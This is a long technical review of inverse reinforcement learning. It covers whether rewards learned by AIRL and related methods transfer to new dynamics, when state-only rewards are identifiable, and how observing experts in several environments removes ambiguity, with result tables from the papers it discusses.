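In their simplest task, a point mass moves to a goal at the centre of an open area. The learner received four five-step demonstrations, each from a different direction. AIRL learned a reward that was high along the four demonstrated paths, which together form an X, and low everywhere else. Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from starting points the demonstrations had not covered. The table gives the squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode, averaged over three training runs, so lower is better.

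| Method | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, original starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

AIRL's reward passed the control here and failed only from the new starts. The size of that failure is very uncertain, because AIRL's result of 0.53 had a standard error of 0.78. The f-IRL result is more certain, with a standard error of 0.15.

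Guided cost learning, the ancestor of GAN-GCL, failed the control. Its own policy reached the goal almost exactly, but new policies trained on its reward ended far from the goal, even when they began at the original starting positions. These runs last only five steps, so the high variance of long trajectories can't be the reason. A more likely explanation is that the reward is reliable only near the final policy. This may also explain some of GAN-GCL's problems in longer tasks.

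AIRL's reward in this task was highest close to the goal, at the centre where the arms of the X meet. But an agent that starts between the arms gets the same low reward wherever it moves, so it has to find the high-reward region by chance. New policies were trained for 5 million steps in the main test. When Szot and colleagues trained a new policy on AIRL's reward for 15 million steps instead, it did reach the goal, with a squared distance of 0.08. A learned reward can therefore have nearly the right optimal policy, which is all that the definition of disentanglement requires, and still be a poor reward to learn from.

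Szot and colleagues' method, BC-IRL, fits the reward by its effect on a policy. It trains the policy for one step on the current reward, then compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states. It differentiates through the training step to find what small change to the reward would have brought those actions closer together, and makes that change. The policy explores as it trains, so BC-IRL also adjusts the reward in states that the demonstrations don't contain. In the point-mass task, it produced a reward that rises smoothly towards the goal from every direction.

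A harder test uses a simulated robot arm, which has 20 steps to bring its tip within 10 cm of a goal. The training goals lie in a cube with 20 cm sides, and the test goals come from larger cubes that contain it. The second column of the table gives the share of the larger cube's volume that the training cube fills, and the other columns give success rates.

| Side of the test cube | Share covered in training | AIRL, policy copied | AIRL, new policy on its reward | BC-IRL, new policy on its reward |
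|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 51% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| 40 cm | 13% | 57% | 94% | 100% |
| 55 cm | 5% | 38% | 34% | 76% |

With the 40 cm cube, retraining on AIRL's reward gave 94% success, compared with 57% for copying the policy. With the 55 cm cube, retraining brought no benefit over copying. When Szot and colleagues removed the training region from the test, AIRL's reward gave almost the same results, with success rates of 98%, 88% and 34%. The reward evidently stays useful for some distance outside its training data, but not beyond that.

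BC-IRL did much better on the largest cube, but these experiments don't show how well its reward would work if a wall were moved or a leg were damaged. In a version of the point-mass task with an obstacle in front of the goal, BC-IRL had to learn an asymmetric reward, although the task was still just to reach the goal. That reward may have depended on the obstacle's position. If so, moving the obstacle could make the reward misleading, and limiting the reward's inputs to states would not have prevented this.

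### A lander in the wind

A more recent transfer test does change the dynamics. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) proposes an inverse reinforcement learning method called PIRO and tests it on LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land safely. The experimenters learned a reward in calm conditions, then added random wind and trained a new policy on the same reward. They report that the new policy performs well and illustrate this with pictures of the lander's behaviour with and without wind.

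Wind is a much gentler change than a moved wall. A gust pushes the lander slightly off course, but firing an engine still has roughly its old effect, so the expected value of the next state probably shifts only a little at each step. Even a strongly entangled reward might still work after such a small change, and so might a copied policy. The GAIL row in Fu and colleagues' table is useful because it shows that the old behaviour fails in the new maze and on the new ant. Without a similar baseline for the lander, we can't tell whether PIRO's reward is free of the old dynamics or whether the wind was too weak to expose them.

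## Does a reward that depends only on the state solve the problem?

A state-only reward solves the problem under some conditions, but many tasks don't meet them. Each action must have a single possible outcome in a given state, the true reward must depend only on the state, and the states must be sufficiently connected. A perfectly trained state-only AIRL then recovers the true reward up to a constant, and this reward transfers to any dynamics. If any of these conditions fails, a state-only reward can account for the expert's behaviour in training and still lead a new agent to behave wrongly.

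### How AIRL separates the reward from the shaping

AIRL uses the single-step discriminator D = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)), but replaces the unrestricted score f(s,a) with

f(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Fu and colleagues train g and h together in GAIL's loop, with a different discriminator and reward. The program fits both functions by logistic regression to tell the expert's transitions from the learner's. It then gives each of the learner's transitions the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s). Any reinforcement learning method can update the policy on this reward. The shaping in h helps the learner during training, but the experimenter keeps only g afterwards.

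To see why g should end up as the true reward, recall that the ideal single-step score is the expert's advantage. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward is r(s), the advantage of a step is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). Training therefore has to satisfy

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

for every transition that can occur. Setting g = r and h = V works, but there could be other solutions. Moving everything about the current state to one side gives

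[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s') − h(s')]

The left side doesn't depend on where the agent goes next. If the agent can go from s to either of two states, V − h must therefore be the same at both. When enough of these comparisons connect the states, h differs from V by one constant c everywhere, and

h = V + c, g = r + (1 − γ)c

The argument fails if g can also depend on the action. Then h could be zero and g could equal the whole advantage, which would fit the expert equally well but leave the learned reward fully entangled.

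Fu and colleagues treat the leftover constant as harmless, which is correct if runs never end. But if the agent can end a run, a positive constant rewards it for stalling, as GAIL's reward does. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how to avoid this by treating a finished run as continuing forever in an extra state with its own learned reward, so that the agent collects the constant whether or not it finishes.

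### How connected must the states be?

Fu and colleagues call the requirement on the states decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. This is true, for example, if the agent can eventually get from any state to any other and can also stay where it is.

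Their Theorem 5.1 applies to any inverse reinforcement learning method. By this theorem, if the true reward depends only on the state, the training dynamics are decomposable, and a learned state-only reward produces the expert's policy in training, then the learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) describes what goes wrong without decomposability. If the states fall into two classes and every step leads from one class to the other, then adding c to the reward in one class and subtracting c/γ in the other leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

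For example, suppose a courier alternates between a depot and two customers, one with a small order and one with a large order. The discount factor is 0.9, and there is no entropy bonus. The learned reward adds 9 at the depot and subtracts 10 at each customer.

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Each step at the depot | 0 | 9 |
| Each step at the small order | 1 | −9 |
| Each step at the large order | 3 | −7 |
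| Discounted total for always delivering large orders | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Discounted total for waiting at the depot forever | 0 | 90 |

In training, the courier can't stop and wait. Each 9 at the depot is followed by a −10, which the discount reduces to −9, so the additions cancel and large orders remain the best choice. No amount of data from this environment could rule out the learned reward. The depot and the customers are never linked, because no state leads to both. The ambiguity does no harm as long as the courier still has to alternate between the depot and customers in the new environment. But if the new depot has a parking bay, an agent trained on the learned reward will park there and never deliver anything.

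Strict alternation is unusual, but decomposability can also fail on an ordinary map. In the blocked-route example, the agent could go from S through N to the goal, or take the longer route through F1 and F2. No state leads both to F2 and to somewhere else, so F2 has no links. A state-only reward that adds 1 at N and F1 and subtracts 0.9 at S leaves both routes' totals unchanged in training. Once the barrier traps the agent at N, the agent collects the added 1 on every step, so going Left to N scores 8.1 and going Right to F1 scores 0.729. The agent therefore takes the blocked route even though the reward depends only on the state.

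Fu and colleagues say that all the environments in their experiments are decomposable, although they don't show how they checked. The claim is plausible for a simulated body, because slightly different forces move it from one state to many neighbouring ones.

### Is a state-only reward the only kind that transfers?

Fu and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 goes in the other direction: a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. Read literally, this is false. Take a state-only true reward r(s) and add shaping:

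r'(s,s') = r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

By Ng and colleagues' theorem, r' produces the same optimal policy as r under every transition function, provided the discount stays the same and no time limit ends episodes early. So r' meets the definition of a disentangled reward even though it depends on the next state.

The proof in their Appendix B does not cover this kind of reward. It is meant to show that any reward that depends on the action or the next state fails under some dynamics. But its only evidence is the three-state example in which two actions swap destinations, with no discounting and a table that assigns a fixed reward to each state-action pair. After the swap, the table's rewards still match the old destinations, whereas a shaping term computed from the actual next state would match the new ones. The example also shows only that one reward fails, which does not prove that every reward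 that depends on the action or the next state can fail.

A narrower version of the theorem is true. If the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that is disentangled for all dynamics can't depend on the action. In an environment where every action in a state leads to the same next state, a soft-optimal agent under the true reward is indifferent between the actions. A learned reward that depends on the action would make the agent prefer some actions over others, so it isn't disentangled for those dynamics. This proof doesn't rule out a learned reward that depends on the next state.

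The true reward must also be state-only. Fu and colleagues assume this in the appendix but leave it out of the theorem. If the true reward depends on the action, it is itself a disentangled reward that isn't state-only.

Transferring the reward doesn't strictly require discarding h. In a deterministic environment, a perfectly learned f(s,s') would also transfer if the program computed it from the new environment's actual transitions, and its shaping could speed up learning where V is still roughly right. The restriction on g is still useful because it prevents g from absorbing the shaping in a form that depends on the old dynamics.

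### Rewards that depend on actions

Suppose our cyclist can ride to the next junction with or without ringing the bell, and dislikes ringing it. Both actions lead to the same state, so f(s,s') gives them the same score. The expert almost never rings the bell, but the discriminator cannot represent this preference, and a new agent trained on g has no incentive to avoid ringing it.

Engineers can sometimes work around this by including the previous action in the state. The penalty for ringing the bell then becomes a penalty for being in a state where the bell has just rung. This works if the penalty depends only on the action. If it also depends on where the cyclist was, the state must include the previous location, and decomposability fails because states that record different previous locations never share a predecessor. The shaping ambiguity then returns.

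The restriction can also make imitation worse in the original environment. Fu and colleagues included both versions of AIRL in their imitation benchmark, with these average true returns over five runs:

| AIRL's reward term | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and action | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| State only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

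The loss is small on Pendulum and Swimmer and moderate on Ant, but on Half-Cheetah the state-only version scores less than half as much as the unrestricted one. A likely reason is that the state-only version's f is always a function of the current state plus a function of the next state. If the true reward penalises effort, the expert's log-probabilities generally can't be written as such a sum, so the discriminator can't reach its ideal. Fu and colleagues don't test this explanation. An engineer who only wants to copy the expert in the original environment would do better with the unrestricted version.

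The restriction isn't the only way to identify a reward. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses the same probability model as dynamic discrete choice, which economists use to infer preferences from decisions. Economists there often rely on an anchor action, whose reward is known in every state. For instance, an analyst might assume that waiting always earns 0. If a₀ is the anchor action, the soft-optimal identity gives

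V(s) = r(s,a₀) − log π_E(a₀|s) + γE[V(s')], with s' drawn from T(·|s,a₀)

The only unknown is V, and the equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. The rewards of all the other actions then follow from r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]. The method still works when rewards depend on actions and when outcomes are random. But it requires the dynamics of the training environment, or a good estimate of them, and if the anchor is wrong, the other rewards will be wrong too.

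### When outcomes are random

Fu and colleagues prove that AIRL recovers the reward, but their proof covers only deterministic dynamics. When transitions are random, they suggest treating f(s,a,s') as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also limits many of AIRL's key results to deterministic environments, and the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the recovery result under the same condition.

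The single-sample view has a problem because f can vary with luck, while the ideal discriminator does not depend on it. In the Safe and Risky example, the discriminator must score Risky the same whether the coin lands on Win or Lose. Since f includes h(s'), h must be equal at Win and Lose. The agent has only one action in those states, with log-probability 0, so g must be equal there too. If g is 6 after Safe, it is 5 at both Win and Lose, where the true rewards are 10 and 0. Like the perfect trajectory score, state-only AIRL therefore leads a new agent to favour Safe even when Risky always wins, although the true reward depends only on the state.

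One step in the proof of Theorem 5.1 requires deterministic dynamics, although the theorem doesn't assume them. If r' and r produce the same policy in training, then r'(s) = r(s) + γE[φ(s')] − φ(s) for some function φ. Neither reward depends on the action, so the average E[φ(s')] must be the same for every action available in s. Fu and colleagues conclude that φ must be equal at all the states that can follow s. This follows if every action has only one outcome, but if outcomes are random, only the averages have to be equal.

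The proof therefore supports a different condition, that state-only rewards are determined up to a constant exactly when constant functions are the only φ whose average value at the next state never depends on the action. This is equivalent to decomposability in deterministic environments but can be much stricter in random ones. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* gives an example with only one action, in which every transition is possible. All the states are linked, but the agent has no choices, so its behavior reveals nothing about its reward.

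Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, modify AIRL for random environments. They learn a model T̂ of the transitions and use it to average the shaping term:

f(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[h(s')] − h(s), with s' drawn from T̂(·|s,a)

This removes the bias in the Safe and Risky example, because f no longer depends on how the coin lands. The true reward, with R equal to 10 at Win and 0 at Lose, now fits the expert's choices. But the new formula doesn't identify it, because those choices depend only on the average of the two values, so 5 and 5 or 0 and 10 would fit equally well.

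Zhan and colleagues let R depend on the action too, which again makes it possible to hide shaping in the reward. They prove that the shaped reward keeps the optimal policy under all transition dynamics, but this holds only if the program recomputes the average for each new environment. If it freezes all of f after training, the shaping still contains the old T̂, which is the entangled form described in the earlier sections.

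Their experiments test imitation in noisy environments. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the interaction steps of five simulated control tasks and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. On three locomotion tasks, the best true returns were:

| Task | Demonstrations | AIRL | Zhan and colleagues' method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10 | 2,092.2 | 2,408.4 | 1,786.0 |
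| Half-Cheetah | 10 | 463.9 | 888.6 | 1,567.4 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1,000 | 708.7 | 1,162.8 | 1,113.5 |
| Walker2d | 10 | 1,170.5 | 2,509.0 | 3,109.4 |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 3,051.3 | 3,497.8 | 3,268.9 |

AIRL trained for 10 million steps on these tasks and the new method for 1 million, so the gap is impressive as a result about efficiency. However, the new method also trains its policy on simulated runs from the learned model, and Zhan and colleagues found that this contributed a crucial part of the efficiency gain. None of these comparisons involved training a new policy on a frozen reward under changed dynamics, so they don't show whether the new reward transfers better than AIRL's.

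### Is the learning algorithm to blame?

Other researchers have found that AIRL's rewards transfer poorly, in some cases after they replaced its original policy optimiser, TRPO, with soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly, so it needs fewer interactions with the environment. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) defend AIRL by separating two uses of SAC. They find that SAC improves AIRL's imitation, especially with several policy updates for each discriminator update, but that the learned reward then transfers badly.

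To fix this, they learn the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains only on fresh runs, and then use SAC to train the new policy on that reward. They tested this on five transfer tasks. Three change the layout of a maze, one disables some of the simulated ant's legs, and one doubles the length of its legs.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report results for the same tasks over five random seeds. The combination of PPO and SAC performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all five. Rewards learned with SAC did poorly, whichever algorithm trained the new policy. This is evidence that the choice of optimiser affects transfer, and it could explain some of the disagreement between published AIRL results.

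The explanations are less convincing. Zhang and colleagues prove that the reward learned with SAC contains an extra term,

γα E[log π*(a'|s')]

where α is SAC's temperature. The term depends on the old policy, and thus on the old dynamics. But the proof pairs an expert who maximises reward alone with a learner who also collects an entropy bonus. In AIRL's own theory, both the expert and the learner are soft-optimal, and at equal temperatures the extra term cancels. Zhang and colleagues say that Theorem 5.1 uses the ordinary Bellman equation without entropy, but Fu and colleagues' proof uses the soft one.

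The term is also zero for an ordinary optimal expert who has one best action in each state, because that expert takes the action with probability 1 and log 1 is 0. The theorem does describe a mismatch between the assumed expert and the real one, which could well occur in experiments but isn't specific to SAC.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou instead blame high variance in training. Their calculation applies to algorithms that reweight old experience by the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the old policy's. These ratios vary more as the policies move apart, which makes updates noisier. But standard SAC doesn't use these ratios, so the calculation doesn't directly explain its failures.

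Both papers also replace decomposability with a condition on a matrix. Let P contain the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, averaged over the expert's actions, and let I be the identity matrix. The proposed condition for transfer is

rank(P − I) = number of states − 1

In plain terms, the condition is that there is only one region the expert can enter and never leave. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou call this condition necessary and sufficient, and they argue for it in the limit where γ approaches 1.

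The courier example passes this test because the depot and the customers form one such region, but the learned reward can still add 9 in one place and subtract 10 in the others. The proof identifies which functions φ leave the reward unchanged, but it needs to identify which ones change the reward without changing the policy.

The test can also reject a reward that is safe. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states. The agent can never leave the first or the third, and from the middle state it moves to each of the three with probability one third. This example fails the test although its states are decomposable. But the same P arises if the middle state has three actions, each leading with certainty to a different state, and the expert picks them equally often. Theorem 5.1 then applies, and the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant. P averages over the actions,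 so it loses the differences between them that identify the reward.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also use random matrix theory to show that the condition holds with high probability in large environments with unknown dynamics. They conclude that AIRL's framework isn't responsible for poor transfer. This conclusion doesn't follow, however large the environment is, because meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the reward is fixed.

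### Letting the reward use actions again

Another approach lets the reward depend on actions but discourages it from encoding the dynamics. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, do this with a method called DARL. They identify two problems with adversarial rewards: the rewards depend on the training dynamics and on the policy the discriminator last trained against.

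To reduce the first, DARL compresses the state and the action into separate codes and gives the discriminator only the codes. A second network predicts the next state from them. DARL trains the codes to help the discriminator and to make the true next state hard to predict, with a weight η balancing the two aims. If the codes reveal little about where an action leads, the discriminator should be less able to reward the action for where it led in the original environment.

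The second problem is forgetting, which probably spoiled AIRL's rewards in the repeated maze experiment. Luo and colleagues show it directly in GAIL on Half-Cheetah, where the final discriminator gave poor runs higher rewards than good ones. DARL therefore saves a copy of its discriminator every 5 iterations, for a total of 100 copies over 500 iterations, and uses their average as the final reward. The early copies can guide an agent that has just started learning, and the late copies can guide one that is nearly as good as the expert.

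Luo and colleagues learned rewards under normal gravity and trained new policies under 20 gravity settings, sampled from a range of about half to nearly twice Earth's. They measured how often the learned reward and the true reward agreed on whether an update had improved the policy:

| Task | DARL | AIRL, state only | AIRL, state and action | GAIL with stored runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
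| Half-Cheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.74 |

DARL is far ahead on every task. Its new policies also earned about as much true reward as policies trained on the true reward, and at least as much as a copied GAIL policy. However, each reward is scored on the policies it trained. If a reward works well, its policies improve steadily, which makes agreement easier.

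The last column of the table suggests that forgetting explains much of the difference. The version of GAIL in that column does nothing about the dynamics and only keeps old runs as training examples for the discriminator. It still beats state-only AIRL on all four tasks, though only narrowly on Half-Cheetah. Compressing the codes also matters. With η set to 0 on Half-Cheetah, DARL's reward trained a policy under normal gravity, but the policy learned nothing when gravity changed.

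DARL has no counterpart to Theorem 5.1. The current state of a simulated body already predicts its next state well, so hiding the next state also hides information about the current one, some of which the reward may need. Luo and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to η. If η is too small, the codes retain the old dynamics, and if it is too large, they lose information about the task. Choosing η well probably requires a test in the new environment, where the engineer may have no true reward to check against.

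*oIRL*, a 2020 extension of AIRL, learns rewards for several options, which are reusable pieces of behaviour, along with a policy that chooses between them. Dividing the reward this way could make complicated behaviour easier to represent, but it doesn't show how much of each part is shaping.

More recently, *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) trained two encoders, one for the dynamics and one for the goal. Contrastive training, which pulls related examples together and pushes unrelated ones apart, encourages each encoder to ignore what the other represents. The reward can then combine a goal and dynamics that each appeared in training, but never together. Gui and colleagues report successful transfer to such pairings in continuous control and simulated robotics, with limited supervision in the new setting.

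A method like this can learn which features belong to the goal and which to the dynamics only if the goal and the dynamics vary separately in its training examples. Villin and colleagues also rely on varied dynamics, and their method chooses the dynamics under which it observes the expert.

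## How many environments must the expert be seen in?

Two environments can be enough if they differ in the right way and the observer knows the expert's policy in each exactly. One is usually not enough unless the observer already knows something about the reward, for instance that it depends only on the state. When demonstrations are limited, how much the environments differ also matters, because two nearly identical environments leave almost as much uncertainty about the reward as one.

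### What one environment leaves open

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch work out every reward that could explain a soft-optimal expert in a single environment. Pick any number v(s) for each state and, at temperature 1, define

r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

An expert with this reward follows the policy π_E and has value function v. No other reward that depends on state and action produces π_E.

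The last two terms are potential shaping averaged over the next state, which changes the expert's values but not its policy. Setting v to the expert's real value function gives the true reward, and setting v to zero gives the entangled reward that the single-step classifier learns.

With 20 states and 5 actions, the reward has 100 entries. In each state the expert's five action probabilities add up to one, so they supply four independent numbers, or 80 in total. That leaves 20 numbers undetermined, one v(s) for each state, however many demonstrations the observer has. One of these 20 only adds a constant to the whole reward, which is harmless if runs never end. The other 19 can change what a new agent does when the dynamics change.

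### What a second environment adds

The choice between Safe and Risky shows how a second environment removes the freedom. With the fair coin, the expert's choices show that Risky is worth 5 and Safe is worth 6, but not whether the prizes for winning and losing are 10 and 0 or 5 and 5.

Now suppose that the observer also watches the expert with a bent coin that wins 90% of the time. The expert takes Risky on 95% of runs, which means that Risky is now worth 3 more than Safe. If w and l are the two prizes, the observer has two equations:

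0.5w + 0.5l = 5

0.9w + 0.1l = 9

The only solution is w = 10 and l = 0, the true prizes. A new agent can use them with any coin.

The general argument has the same form. Each environment gives its own expression for the shared reward, with its own unknown value function, and the two expressions must agree:

log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')]

With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 equations in 40 unknowns. The equations still hold when a suitable constant is added to each value function, so they can determine at most 39 of the 40 unknowns. If they determine 39, the observer knows the reward up to an additive constant.

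Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent equations it represents. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

rank [ E − γ₁T₁ , E − γ₂T₂ ] = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. The matrix has one row for each state-action pair. E picks out the value of the current state, and T₁ and T₂ average over the next state in the two environments.

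Random environments seem to pass the rank test easily. Rolland and colleagues generated random dynamics with 18 states and 5 actions under 100 random seeds, and the rank was 35, the highest possible, every time. A 100-cell grid also passed when the environments differed only in how often the agent slipped to a random neighbouring cell (20% or 40% of moves).

### Patience and deadlines

The dynamics don't have to change if the observer can watch two experts who share a reward but discount the future differently. Suppose two cyclists have the same tastes, but one is more patient. Any difference in their choices must come from the value they place on later states, because their immediate rewards are the same.

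This works only if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. Rolland and colleagues show that the condition is the same one that lets an observer identify a state-only reward from a single expert. Under this condition, any function of the state whose average at the next state never depends on the action must be constant. The observer must also know both discount factors. Skalse and Abate prove that, under all the standard models of an expert, a wrong discount factor can produce a reward with the wrong optimal policy.

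A known deadline can even make one environment sufficient. Suppose that the reward function stays the same throughout a run and nothing has any value after the last step. On that step, only immediate rewards matter to the expert, so its action probabilities reveal the differences between those rewards. One step earlier, the immediate rewards are the same, but the expert also considers where each action leads. Subtracting the last step's log-odds from the earlier step's isolates the value of the next states.

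Cao and colleagues extend a result by Kim and colleagues to prove that this can identify the reward up to a constant. When the dynamics are deterministic, identification is guaranteed if the agent can get from any state to any other, the lengths of its possible round trips have no common divisor greater than 1, and the run is long enough. The courier who alternates between a depot and customers fails the round-trip condition because every round trip takes an even number of steps. The observer also needs many runs, since the expert's policy is different at each step before the deadline.

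### What no number of environments can reveal

An observer cannot learn some parts of a reward, however many environments they see the expert in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any task with an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what the agent does. For example, a cyclist may love or hate rain, but if the choice of route doesn't affect the weather, this preference adds the same expected amount to every route's reward. An observer could watch the cyclist in a hundred climates without learning whether they like rain.

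The courier example has a similar problem. Whether the courier is at the depot or with a customer depends only on where it was at the previous step, so every environment with strict alternation leaves the same ambiguity.

An unknown preference about the weather does no harm as long as the new agent can't control the weather either. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask for less than full identification, only that every reward that explains the observed experts also gives the right policy in one particular new environment. This holds exactly when watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. They express this as a second rank condition, which compares the equations with and without the new environment.

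Rolland and colleagues ran an experiment on a grid where wind pushes the agent and the wind's direction is part of the state. Once they had observed four experts under different wind patterns, observing more added no information. The reward was still not identifiable, but a policy trained on the learned reward was optimal under a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced. They suspect that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

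Their other example is a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model has 400 states, so fully identifying the reward would need a rank of 799, but two levels of volatility gave only 552. The learned reward still predicted the firm's behaviour when volatility was 15 times the higher of those two levels.

Prior knowledge helped even more. If the observer knows that the firm's reward is a weighted sum of three accounting quantities (output, existing capital and new investment), the observer has to find only three weights instead of 8,000 reward entries. The two environments then identify the reward exactly, with no free constant. This requires knowing the right three quantities, which an economist might know for a firm but an engineer may not know for a robot.

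### How different is different enough?

The rank condition is either met or not met, and it assumes that the observer knows the expert's policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that two environments can meet the condition and still be almost useless when the observer has only demonstrations.

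The Safe and Risky example shows why. If the bent coin wins 51% of the time instead of 90%, the two equations are still independent, so the rank condition still holds. But Risky's value changes by only 0.1, from 5 to 5.1, and the observer has to infer the gap between the prizes from that change. If each estimate of Risky's value could be off by 0.05, the estimated change could be anything from 0 to 0.2, and the inferred gap anything from 0 (equal prizes) to 20. With the 90% coin and the same errors, the inferred gap is between 9.75 and 10.25.

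Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, one with a reward of 1 and the other with none. In one environment, the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next. The other environment is the same, except that one action in the unrewarded state changes the odds of the next state by a small amount β. When actions have no effect, the expert picks them at random, and so would an expert with the opposite reward. At a discount factor of 0.9 and β = 0.01, the true expert takes that one action on about 49.8% of visits, while an expert who disliked the rewarded state would take it on about 50.2%. Telling the two apart reliably would require roughly 200,000 observed choices.

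Learning a reversed reward matters once the agent has real control over its state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour test the reversed reward in an environment where the agent can choose to stay in the rewarded state or leave it. A soft-optimal agent would leave on 34% of steps if trained on the true reward and 64% if trained on the reversed one.

### The angle between two ambiguities

To measure how different two environments are, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour treat each reward as a point in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. The example has 20 states and 5 actions, so the space has 100 dimensions. All the rewards that explain the expert in one environment form a flat, 20-dimensional surface. The second environment gives another such surface, and the true reward lies where the two surfaces meet.

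Finding where two streets cross on a blurred map is much the same. We can locate the crossing well if the streets meet at a right angle, but if they are nearly parallel, the blurred strips overlap for a long way and the crossing could be anywhere along the overlap.

Surfaces with many dimensions have several angles between them, called principal angles. The smallest is always zero here, because both surfaces allow a constant to be added to the reward. The next smallest determines how well the observer can locate the true reward. The rank condition requires only that this second angle isn't exactly zero.

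Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

constant × ε̂ / sin²(θ₂/2)

where θ₂ is the second principal angle. By this formula, the bound for two environments at an angle of 2° is about 800 times looser than for two at 60°.

The bound is more useful for identifying what matters than for making predictions. Its constant grows exponentially with how far ahead the expert looks. For 5 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards no larger than the temperature, the constant exceeds 10¹⁷, so no realistic amount of data would make the guarantee useful. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and reflect the worst case.

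Their experiment supports the role of the angle. It used two experts on a windy grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, and varied the probability of a gust from 1% to 100%. Stronger wind made the two environments more different and increased the second angle. It also brought the learned rewards closer to the true one, and they transferred better both to a south wind and to a grid where the actions had swapped directions. Each expert gave between a thousand and a million demonstrations, far more than a robotics laboratory could collect from people.

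An engineer who wants to check the rank condition usually has to estimate the transition probabilities, and a tiny error in them can make a matrix appear to have full rank when it doesn't. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for this error. The second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, which measures how close the matrix is to losing rank, must exceed the estimation error multiplied by √(2|A|) and by the larger discount factor, where |A| is the number of actions. With 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.8 times the error.

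### The impossibility result and AIRL

Skalse and Abate's results for a single environment look much more negative. They cover experts who are perfectly optimal, Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal. If the new environment's dynamics differ in any state, the expert's behaviour can't guarantee that the learned reward has the right optimal policy there. The same is true if the new agent has a different discount factor, unless actions never affect which state comes next.

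Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. However slightly the dynamics change, some rewards that explain the same expert are a distance of 1 apart in the new environment.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to sufficiently similar dynamics. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result because the two theorems make different assumptions about how large the rewards may be. Suppose a learned reward contains a potential of 1,000 at some state, averaged over the old dynamics. If the probability of reaching that state rises from 50% to 51% and the discount factor is 0.9, the reward is wrong by 0.9 × 1,000 × 0.01, or 9 per step. Skalse and Abate allow potentials of any size, so a small change in the dynamics can always produce a large error, whereas Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the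 size of the rewards, which also limits the error. In practice, regularising the reward network may provide some of the same protection, though only against small changes.

Another reason AIRL's positive theorem is compatible with the impossibility result is that the theorem covers only state-only rewards, whereas Skalse and Abate allow the reward to depend on the state, the action and the next state. The averaged potential generally differs from one action to another, so under the theorem's conditions a state-only reward can vary only by an added constant. By assuming that the reward depends only on the state, the engineer removes ambiguity that would otherwise take a second environment to remove.

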